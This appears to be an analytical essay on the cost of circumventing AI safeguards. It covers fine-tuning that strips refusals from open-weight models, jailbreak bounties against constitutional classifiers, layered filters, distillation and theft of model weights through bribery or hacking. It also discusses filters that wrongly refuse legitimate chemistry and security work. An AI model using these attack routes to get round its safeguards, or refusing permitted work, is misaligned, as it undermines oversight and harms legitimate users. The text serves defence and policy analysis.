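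Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to each of three models, and none withstood their strongest attacks. One well-known method, TAR, reduced the worst compliance score by 0.12 on a model that TAR's inventors had prepared. But the defence also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack, which made the model much less useful.

The defences did better against a weak attack that used at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. After careful adjustment, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's compliance score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But an attacker with a copy of the weights has no reason to choose the weak attack, and against the strong one, no version of the two defences the researchers adjusted got the score below 0.82.

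Many of these defences also depend on the attacker using the expected method. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested five of them, including TAR and Booster. Their designers had assumed that an attacker would need to fine-tune the model, but simpler attacks without training could also get around the defences. Adding another safeguard to TAR made it relatively more robust, though the history of the field suggests waiting for outside testing before relying on this improvement.

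### Fine-tuning through a company's own service

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private version and runs it on its own computers. Qi and colleagues used such a service for their ten-example attack, and Zhan and colleagues later used one to remove the safety training of another closed model.

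*MAIAM* describes such attacks as far cheaper when the weights are public. The early dollar figures don't support this, since the attack on the commercial model cost at most a few dollars and the company supplied the hardware. The larger difference is that a company that keeps its weights private can inspect the training data, test the finished model, and delete it if it behaves badly. It can also run its usual classifiers on the model's answers and close the customer's account.

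Some defences therefore suit a company that does the fine-tuning itself but not one that publishes the weights. Hossain and colleagues point out that a provider can change how the training works or repair the model afterwards. One such repair would be to copy the refusal direction back into a customer's model. A customer with the weights on his own computer could skip the repair or undo it.

Screening training data is hard because attackers can disguise harmful examples or mix a few into a large harmless dataset. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists reliable detection of disguised data as an unsolved problem. Providers also can't ban every customer whose model starts refusing less, because that happens to honest customers too. But the need for disguise limits attackers, since an attack with only a little harmful data is closer to the weak attack that Booster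 resisted than to the strong one that defeated it.

The price of a training job is a poor estimate of the cost of attacking a hosted model. In a hypothetical example, a job costs $5, a new account costs $50, and the provider catches nine attempts out of ten and closes the account each time. The attacker would need ten attempts on average, spending $50 on jobs and $450 on replacing closed accounts, for a total of $500. The attacker would then have to use the altered model without drawing attention to it.

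### When the model never learned the subject

If the developer kept a dangerous subject out of the original training data, removing refusals isn't enough, and the attacker's cost has two parts:

attack cost = cost of training + cost of obtaining the missing knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how much protection filtering the training data gives. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used the full collection of text for one model and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

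The filter first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms and kept any with fewer than two of them. This step kept about 92% of the documents and took almost no computation. The stricter version of the filter removed all the rest. The milder version sent part of the remaining text to a small classifier, which could keep harmless biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

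The researchers tested what the models had learned with questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Many of the questions were easy to guess. The longest of the four answers was correct 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. On the hardest version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge matched the unfiltered model's.

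The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed. The filtered models still resisted the attack substantially, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after training. One of those defences, which scrambles how a model processes harmful text, failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, because the model still had the harmful knowledge. Fine-tuning on the same articles had no such effect on the filtered models, which had never learned that knowledge.

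The computing for this attack still cost only about $150, for 17 hours on two chips at $4.50 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect the training material to be the main obstacle. Theirs came from a set of 24,453 documents, which was part of a research project that cost more than $200,000. They suggest that a good collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help.

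That estimate is very uncertain. The $200,000 also paid for test questions, and an attacker who can download a suitable collection doesn't have to pay to create one. But the project deliberately avoided the most dangerous information, which could be much harder to obtain.

Filtering could therefore make attack cost rise with harm, at least where the most harmful knowledge is also the scarcest. The cost depends on how scarce the knowledge is, so a dangerous fact that is common in textbooks would be cheap to teach to a model, even if it could kill many people.

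The results may also not carry over to larger models. O'Brien and colleagues used small models that had not been trained for conversation, and a more capable model might infer missing facts from related ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that a version of data filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, perhaps because of how the developer carried it out. It is also unclear whether a developer could filter out hacking skills without losing the programming and security skills that customers want. Filtering is weak against behaviours such as rudeness, probably because a model doesn't need rare documents to learn them.

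The researchers also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats, hoping to make it harder to correct. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the model's score on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Giving the model the missing information

A model trained without material on a subject can still use information about it supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the right abstract. An attacker could supply similar information by connecting an open model to a search engine or a folder of scientific papers.

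Adding the text-scrambling defence to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds less in such cases, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it. This is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project. A beginner may not be able to tell which of 50 papers matter or combine their findings, while a capable model might do both. But a model with no knowledge of a field may search it badly, as human beginners do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports no known direct test of this in large models. Until someone runs one, it is best to treat the cost of training the missing knowledge into a model as an upper limit on how much filtering adds to the cost of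 an attack.

### Adding skill for $36

Attackers can also make a model better at something it already does. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker could improve a model on a small budget. They gave an open model with 32 billion parameters hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. It solved 58% of the test puzzles on the first attempt.

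With eight hours on one leading AI chip, costing less than $36, they raised its success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, so that it solved at least 81% of the puzzles. They used no outside expertise and no stronger model.

Fine-tuning was only one of five methods the researchers tried. Training the model on 33 of its own successful attempts made it better at puzzles it hadn't seen. Too much of this training made its solutions less varied, so repeated attempts helped less. The biggest gain came from letting the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure and try again. An evaluation that gives a model one attempt with fixed instructions can therefore underestimate what an attacker would get from it, even without changing its weights.

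The 40% gain applies to problems that an attacker can restart, such as breaking into a program on his own computer. A company's login page may lock him out after a few wrong guesses, so he has to improve the model beforehand, which the researchers found takes more computing and gains less on a small budget. High-school puzzles are also much easier than most valuable targets.

Hacking suits this kind of improvement because the model gets immediate feedback on whether it succeeded. As Wei writes in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, "you either breached the system or you didn't". For a model helping with a biological weapon, somebody would have to do the laboratory work and report the result, which could take weeks and cost far more than $36 for each attempt.

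## The cost of stealing model weights

Fine-tuning away refusals is cheap for anyone who has the weights. If the developer keeps them private, an attacker has to steal them first.

### What the thief gets

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, account checks or later fixes. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites an estimate that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about $7 for a million words. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million.

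Models become more useful to a thief as they improve, but the theft itself hardly changes, because the thief still has to copy one large file. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and could be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. RAND expected the files to grow, which would make copying easier to notice. But file size depends on the number of parameters, so a better-trained model of the same size takes up no more space, even if it can help with attacks that its predecessor could not.

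### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and sorted attacks by the resources behind them. The table shows roughly the largest operation in each class.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hacker | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker working alone | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
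| 3 | Crime syndicate or industrial spies | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | State hackers on an ordinary operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Class 3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, who have much less money but can already reach sensitive systems.

The budgets understate the resources a state can use in an attack. Paying 100 people an assumed $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year, twice the class 4 budget. States also have legal cover, access to communications networks and tools left over from earlier operations. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's security by the full price of the tools needed to break into it. Its example is a flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. If a state used the flaw in 50 operations (an invented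 number), the cost would be $10,000 per operation.

### Five levels of security

RAND also defines five security levels, each of which should stop the class of attacker with the same number. This is the clearest existing scheme for making attack cost rise in steps. Moving from level 2 to level 3 should protect a company against ten professionals with $1 million, and level 4 should protect it against most operations with 100 people and $10 million.

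Level 1 consists mostly of standard commercial products and good password habits. At level 2, the company keeps the weights only on its servers and has outsiders review its defences. At level 3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an intruder has to get through two independent layers of security. Level 4 has four layers and adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Level 5 has eight layers and keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving customers.

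RAND is less confident about the higher levels. A level 1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a class 5 attacker. The attack cost at levels 4 and 5 is therefore an informed guess.

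Even a good defence can fail against an attacker who keeps trying. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year. If a state made 100 independent attempts on one company, each with a 2% chance of success, it would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

The scheme matches defences to attackers, but it doesn't assign levels to models. A company or government has to do that, usually by setting capability thresholds, for the cost of an attack to rise with the potential harm.

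### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 attack routes, from unpatched software to armed break-ins. For each class of operation, its experts estimated the chance that a single operation could succeed by each route against an average technology company with level 1 security. A selection of their estimates follows.

| Route | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
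| Deceiving staff | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding an unknown software flaw | Under 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribery | Under 20% | Under 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Armed break-in | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

Success here means getting a step closer to the weights, and a complete theft may take several steps. An attacker who needs three steps, each with a 70% chance of success, will complete all of them about a third of the time. But attackers can choose their steps, so they can look for the cheapest route within a company, just as they can choose the cheapest model to attack.

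*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the 2024 report's attacker classes and security levels unchanged. But $10,000 probably buys a more serious attack than it did in 2024, because AI has made it much cheaper to find software flaws. A company that didn't change its defences could therefore fall to a lower security level. Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's first author, expects AI to help weaker attackers in particular (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

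### Work on the highest level

In 2024, RAND judged that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo has since proposed a national programme to reach it. The most detailed later work is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first version of a standard for the Security Level 5 Task Force. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people take part in the task force, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers.

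The standard has 43 requirements and is meant to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. A company could then postpone some of the expense and inconvenience until it had a model that justified them, but it would have to prepare long before it knew how dangerous that model would be.

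One requirement uses the size of the weights as a defence. The standard's chapter on *Security Architecture* calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, so that a thief can't get them out even if other protections fail. At an illustrative limit of one megabit per second, copying two terabytes would take about six months instead of four and a half hours.

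Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A hosted model has to send out text, and a busy site that produces 100,000 tokens a second sends out roughly 400 kilobytes a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the two-terabyte file in about two months. The limit would still give the company much longer to notice the theft.

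### Which attackers companies plan to stop

The companies' own standards have been lower than level 5. In May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic began applying a standard designed to stop most criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. It was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or sophisticated insiders. This is close to RAND's level 3, except that level 3 should also stop insiders.

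Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND's level 2 for a model that could significantly help someone with few resources to build a weapon capable of mass casualties, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The higher level makes sense because states with large data centres would gain most from stealing a model that automates research. Level 2 looks low for the weapons model, because RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in class 3, and a criminal gang that stole the model could sell it to a group without the skill to steal it.

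Outsiders have little evidence of which security levels companies had reached in 2026. An earlier assessment, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most of them at level 2 or 3 and estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading developers may already use measures like those at the lower levels, but that reaching levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works. OpenAI's tighter isolation and encrypted copies for GPT-6 Astra are improvements, but a list of measures doesn't show which attackers they would stop.

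In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would use the time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff away from the teams that build more capable models, partly to work on alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay.

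Delaying the training protects against theft better than delaying the release would, because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, even if they are only partly trained. Classifiers are not needed until customers get access. Six weeks is long enough to restrict access, close known gaps and test the result, but far too short to build the facilities that level 5 requires. The delay should therefore make theft harder for criminals and perhaps for ordinary state operations, but probably not for a top-priority state operation.

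Amodei also wants governments to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic's proposed law includes security requirements for weights, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such requirements would need inspectors, because customers can't see how well a company guards its servers. After studying how regulators enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, RAND likewise named compliance checks as one of four essential elements, with proportionality as a guiding principle.

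### Bribing an insider

A bribe may be the cheapest way to steal weights. A foreign intelligence service could offer an employee $5 million, half of a class 4 budget, and avoid a year of work by 100 people. The employee would risk prison by accepting, and might report the offer instead. But RAND's experts gave even a class 3 attacker a 60–80% chance of success with bribery against an average technology company.

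The risk that someone with access to the weights will be bribed depends heavily on how many people have it. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance of accepting a bribe in a given year, the chance that at least one accepts is 63% with 1,000 people and 3% with 30. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers use the weights without being able to copy them would reduce the conflict between security and research.

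An attacker who can train models may prefer to steal research methods. Methods are harder to guard than weights because an employee can reveal them in a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that stolen weights can be used immediately, whereas a stolen method requires computing power, data and skilled engineers but can improve every later model. A terrorist group would have little use for a training method, but a state or a rival company might value it more than any single model.

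### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one, which requires accounts but no break-in. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At an assumed 5 cents per exchange, 16 million exchanges would have cost $800,000, less than half a per cent of what it cost to train Gemini Ultra. The full cost was higher, because the companies also had to pay for accounts and for training their own models.

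By September, three US agencies had accused six China-based companies of large-scale copying of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In 2024, RAND's experts had estimated that class 3 and 4 attackers had a 20–40% chance of succeeding at distillation. That estimate looks too low for companies satisfied with part of a model's ability, though it may still be reasonable for anyone who wants a close copy. Distillation may also be getting cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI system that could have let a rival learn more from the model's reasoning.

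Safeguards on the original model offer some protection against distillation, because a distiller can learn only from the answers he gets. If a classifier diverts almost every virology question to a weaker model, he will collect few good answers about virology. He can still copy skill in programming and reasoning, which may help with dangerous work later, and he doesn't have to put any safeguards on his copy. The level 5 standard's *Threat Model* therefore treats a model's outputs as something to protect, but a company that sells those outputs can't keep them from its customers.

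### Waiting for an open model

An attacker can also wait for a comparable open model, by most estimates for three to seven months. Researchers told CBS News that China's embrace of open models was narrowing its gap with the United States (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

When an open model is expected to match a stolen one, the stolen weights are worth only the head start they give. If a model's help is worth $50 million a month to a government and an open model will match it in six months, the theft is worth at most $300 million, and less if it takes time. A class 4 operation could easily pay for itself, but a class 5 operation that used its full $1 billion budget would lose money.

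Two things could make theft worth more than this. The thief may get a model that its developer has decided not to release, which could be well ahead of anything available to the public. He may also stay inside the company's network and steal the next model. If he kept stealing new models for three years at the same value per month, the payoff would rise from $300 million to $1.8 billion. Finding an intruder quickly therefore matters even after he has taken one set of weights.

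### Whether states will spend what the weights are worth

There is hardly any public evidence of what it costs to steal a leading model's weights. The budgets in RAND's scheme define its classes and don't come from measured attacks. RAND found one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, apparently through people who already had permission to use them. Those leaks probably cost next to nothing, and they are weak evidence of what it would cost to break into a guarded data centre.

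The public might not know if a state had stolen a model. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

States can afford to try to steal model weights. RAND cites a US military budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and estimates of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. But a full class 5 operation would cost more than North Korea's estimated annual cyber budget, and a rich state would have to move some of its scarce specialists away from spying on foreign governments and armies.

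A state therefore seems unlikely to spend in proportion to the weights' strategic value, especially since it only has to pay for the cheapest route that works. It might spend more if the defence improves, but only up to what the advantage of theft over distillation, waiting or training its own model is worth. For a state with a strong AI industry, that limit could be far below the full value of the weights.

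A state's spending on an attack may also rise in jumps. RAND describes class 5 operations as the handful that a leading state considers most important, so a company that just misses being one of those targets might face $10 million attacks, while one that just qualifies might face a $1 billion attack. A modest improvement in its model, or a political crisis, could turn a company into one of those targets. Since the strongest defences take years to build, the company would have to start on them while it still faced the smaller attacks.

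## Ways to make circumvention cost more where the harm is greater

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its capabilities, so guarding the weights protects the harmless ones as well as the dangerous ones. The other safeguards on a hosted model can be stricter for some subjects than for others, so a developer can choose which subjects should be hardest to attack.

### Strict filters for narrow subjects

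A strict filter does the least damage in subjects that few honest customers ask about. Anthropic has tried strict filtering for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using classifiers that it trains on examples generated from written rules.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, with a best estimate of about 4,700. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers, even at half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 an hour, and the researchers acknowledge that larger rewards might have produced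 stronger attacks.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so hardly anyone would have wanted to use it. A later version covering the same subjects, with better training, wrongly refused about 1.7%. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a model whose classifiers covered chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people got past the first of eight questions, and together they spent about 3,700 hours. No one got past all eight in the first five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

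The successful attack took far fewer than the 3,700 hours, because that total includes the time of everyone who failed. The winning team had two people, who together can't have spent more than about 340 hours in a week. An automatic grader also told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which is help a criminal would lack. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't investigate people who kept triggering them.

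A filter that checks an answer without the question can miss that the answer is harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built classifiers that check both together, and then looked for ways to make them cheaper to run. The researchers raised the top bounty for jailbreaks to as much as $35,000. The table counts "high-risk" jailbreaks, meaning those that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

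| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe of the model's internal activity, then a stronger filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

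The reduction in computation is far more certain than the gain in security. If high-risk jailbreaks succeeded as often per attempt against the last system as against the first, the testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one in 198,000 attempts.

The time needed to break each system followed a similar pattern. Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the first system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the second after 100 hours. They found none for the third in 1,736 hours. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of work. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search later broke one of the best-defended systems for about $330. Hours of failed red-teaming are therefore a poor estimate of the cost of an attack, because a better method can make most of those hours unnecessary.

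At a refusal rate of 0.05%, legitimate users have one request in 2,000 blocked, but some fields may be affected much more than others. If chemistry made up 1% of the traffic and received all the false refusals, chemists would have one request in 20 blocked. Sharma and colleagues did find that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry.

Customers also care how a filter treats them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was changing its approach after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests made to its most capable model. Customers who don't know a request was downgraded can't tell whether a poor answer comes from a filter's mistake or the model's limits.

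### What a second layer adds

An attacker facing two independent filters that each let through one attempt in 100 needs about 10,000 attempts if he learns only whether the whole attempt worked, but about 200 if he can test each filter separately, and the gap widens with each added filter.

| Independent filters | Attacker sees only the joint result | Attacker can test each filter alone |
|---|---|---|
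| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 400 |

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates that a few more defences can offset an enormous increase in the number of attacks on computer networks if the attackers can't learn from failure. If they can, each new defence only adds to their work.

A developer can keep an attacker in the middle column by making every refusal look the same and take the same time. But the honest chemist gets no explanation either, and doesn't know whether to rephrase the question, apply for special access or give up.

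Filters that make the same mistakes destroy much of the gain even if the attacker learns nothing. The chance of passing both is really

chance of passing the first × chance of passing the second, given that the attempt passed the first.

If the second filter misses a tenth of the attacks that get past the first, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts instead of 10,000. If it misses half, he needs 200. If it misses all of them, he needs 100, and the second filter adds computing costs but no protection.

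Sharma and colleagues tested layers of safeguards on a sample of their red-teamers' prompts. About 14% succeeded against a model with refusal training alone, 2% when the researchers added a filter on questions, and 0.5% when they added another on answers. The average number of attempts per success therefore rose from about seven to 50 and then to 200. People had already written these prompts, so the figures don't show how well the layers would work against someone adapting to them.

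Adding a different kind of filter seems to help more than adding another of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues compared two text classifiers with a pair made up of a text classifier and a probe of the model's internal activity. The mixed pair stopped more attacks and cost less to run. Although all the filters had learned from similar examples, the probe's scores matched the text classifier's less closely than a second text classifier's did. Timm and colleagues also recommend independent filters on questions and answers, and compare layered safeguards to an aircraft that can land after losing an engine. The comparison holds as long as the safeguards don't share a weakness that could make them fail together.

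In AI systems, the shared point of failure may be ordinary software. One report in the 2025 test looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that they had connected the classifier incorrectly. It had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but participants still received up to 128 more tokens of text. A third or fourth classifier would not have helped if its flags had gone through the same faulty connection.

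In some systems with two filters, an attack has to get past only one of them. In Anthropic's latest design, a probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger classifier, so an attack that the probe misses never reaches the classifier. Suppose the probe misses one attack in 1,000 and the classifier misses one in 100. About 1.1% of attacks would get through, slightly more than the 1% that would if the classifier screened everything. This design saves computing, but it is safe only if the probe flags almost anything suspicious. Anthropic recovers some of the benefit of layers by combining both filters' scores on the exchanges that reach the classifier.

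### A price on every attempt

Attempts on a hosted model are cheap because the attacker pays only for the text. If each attempt may also cost him his account, the expected price is

price of the query + chance of losing the account × cost of replacing it.

If each query costs $0.02 and carries a 10% chance of losing a $50 account, its expected cost is $0.02 + 0.1 × $50 = $5.02. The 200 attempts that defeat two filters one at a time then cost $1,004 instead of $4, and the 10,000 needed when the attacker sees only the joint result cost $50,200 instead of $200. In the public demonstration, people held about 300,000 chats without any risk of a ban. At these invented prices, the same number of attempts would have cost about $1.5 million.

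Nearly all of the price comes from the account, so it falls sharply if accounts are cheap. With the $4 access that a reseller offered on a Russian forum, the expected price per attempt is $0.42 and the 200 attempts cost $84. An identity check can raise the price. If a banned attacker has to find a new passport and a willing person whose face matches it, at a hypothetical $1,000, each attempt costs about $100 and all 200 cost about $20,000.

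A developer can't simply ban everyone a filter flags. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, a customer who makes 20 harmless requests on each of 250 working days, or 5,000 in a year, can expect two or three false flags. If one flag meant a ban, about 92% of such customers would lose their accounts within the year.

The developer could wait for five flags before acting against an account. Ordinary customers would be much safer, especially if old flags expired, but an attacker could make five times as many attempts per account, which would cut his expected cost from $5.02 to $1.02. A chemist who has one request in 20 blocked would still collect five flags in a week, so even this rule would be too harsh for her. A record of suspicious requests is weak evidence of bad intentions among professionals who work on dangerous subjects, so the developer needs to know who they are.

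Bans also work only while the attacker's requests are being flagged. Once he has a jailbreak that the filters don't detect, his price per request drops back towards two cents.

### Taking away what the attacker has learned

A banned attacker loses an account but keeps everything he has learned about the filters. Repairing the filters can make that knowledge useless.

Lohn assumes that a defender who catches an attacker uses the logs to find and fix every defence the attacker has broken, forcing him to start again. An attacker who separately defeats two filters that each let through one attempt in 100 fails about 198 times. If each failure has a 1% chance of exposing him, he finishes undetected about 14% of the time. If the chance is 10%, he finishes undetected about once in a billion campaigns. If the defender responded only with bans, the attacker would succeed for about $1,000.

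In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break. Each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance that any attacker gets through is below 5%, and doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million.

These results depend on repairs being thorough and immediate, and AI developers' repairs may be neither. Timm and colleagues expect providers to patch the exact wording of widely circulated jailbreaks, while the underlying technique often still works in a new form. An attacker who loses one prompt may therefore lose only an afternoon's work. A chatbot is also unlikely to have 15 independent defences.

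Majumdar and Chavan set out what lasting progress requires in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. Testing must always have some chance of finding each remaining attack, repairs must work, and later updates must not undo them. If there are N possible attacks and testers have at least a chance ε of finding each one in a given round, the probability that some attack remains is at most δ after

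ln(N/δ) / ε

rounds. Take 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one in any week. To be 99% sure of having fixed them all, the developer needs 231 weeks, or more than four years. A thousand times as many attacks would lengthen this to 369 weeks, whereas doubling the weekly chance of discovery would cut it to 116. The speed of the search thus matters much more than the number of holes.

The guarantee is weaker if the number of possible attacks keeps growing, as it does when models accept longer conversations or gain new tools. Each attack still gets fixed eventually, but at any moment another may work.

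Discovery is the easiest part of this work to concentrate on the gravest harms, because a developer can pay larger bounties and run longer tests for them. Fast repair after a successful attack does little against someone who needed only one set of instructions and already has it. A narrow repair usually has almost no effect on legitimate users, but the quickest repair, switching the model off, disrupts them greatly, as ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported in June 2026.

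### Access for people who prove who they are

Verified access distinguishes between customers whose requests look alike. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models "block most cyber work", while approved security professionals get models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets stricter rules where it permits more dangerous work.

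| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of permitted work | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Testing power grids or interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Main checks | Identity or business registration | Also evidence of the team's work and staff background checks | Also authority to test such systems, with a review involving the US government |
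| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Of the measures in use, this comes closest to making circumvention harder as the potential harm increases. It also makes the general filter stronger, because Anthropic can block exploit-writing for anonymous customers without cutting off every professional who needs it.

An attacker can now either defeat the strict filter or gain approved access, and will choose whichever takes less money and effort. One way to get access is to apply under false pretences. To qualify, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference. These requirements would stop an impulsive criminal, but a patient gang could prepare for a year or buy a company that already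 qualifies.

An attacker can also steal an approved user's credentials. Anthropic limits how long a stolen key works by making customers replace their keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would have three and a half days left on average. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

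None of this helps much if the thief controls the computer of someone who is already logged in, and a ten-person testing firm may have little protection against that. Anthropic asks applicants to attest that they have certain protections, such as controls on outgoing network traffic, so the system's security depends partly on whether applicants tell the truth.

Approved users can also rent out their access, so limits on their number matter. If 1,000 organisations each had 75 approved users, and one user in 10,000 was willing to rent out an account in a given year, at least one would almost certainly do so. With 20 organisations of 25 users each, the chance would be about 5%. (Anthropic's page doesn't give the number of members.) But a user who rents out an account runs a much larger risk than an anonymous reseller, because the company knows the user's name and keeps records of their queries.

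This takes honest users' time and reduces their privacy. An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic keeps data on members' use, with some exemptions, and requires separate approval for work on behalf of clients. Members may still find permitted work blocked. A researcher working alone can't apply for the tier that covers exploit development, however skilled or trustworthy she is, which favours established firms over newcomers.

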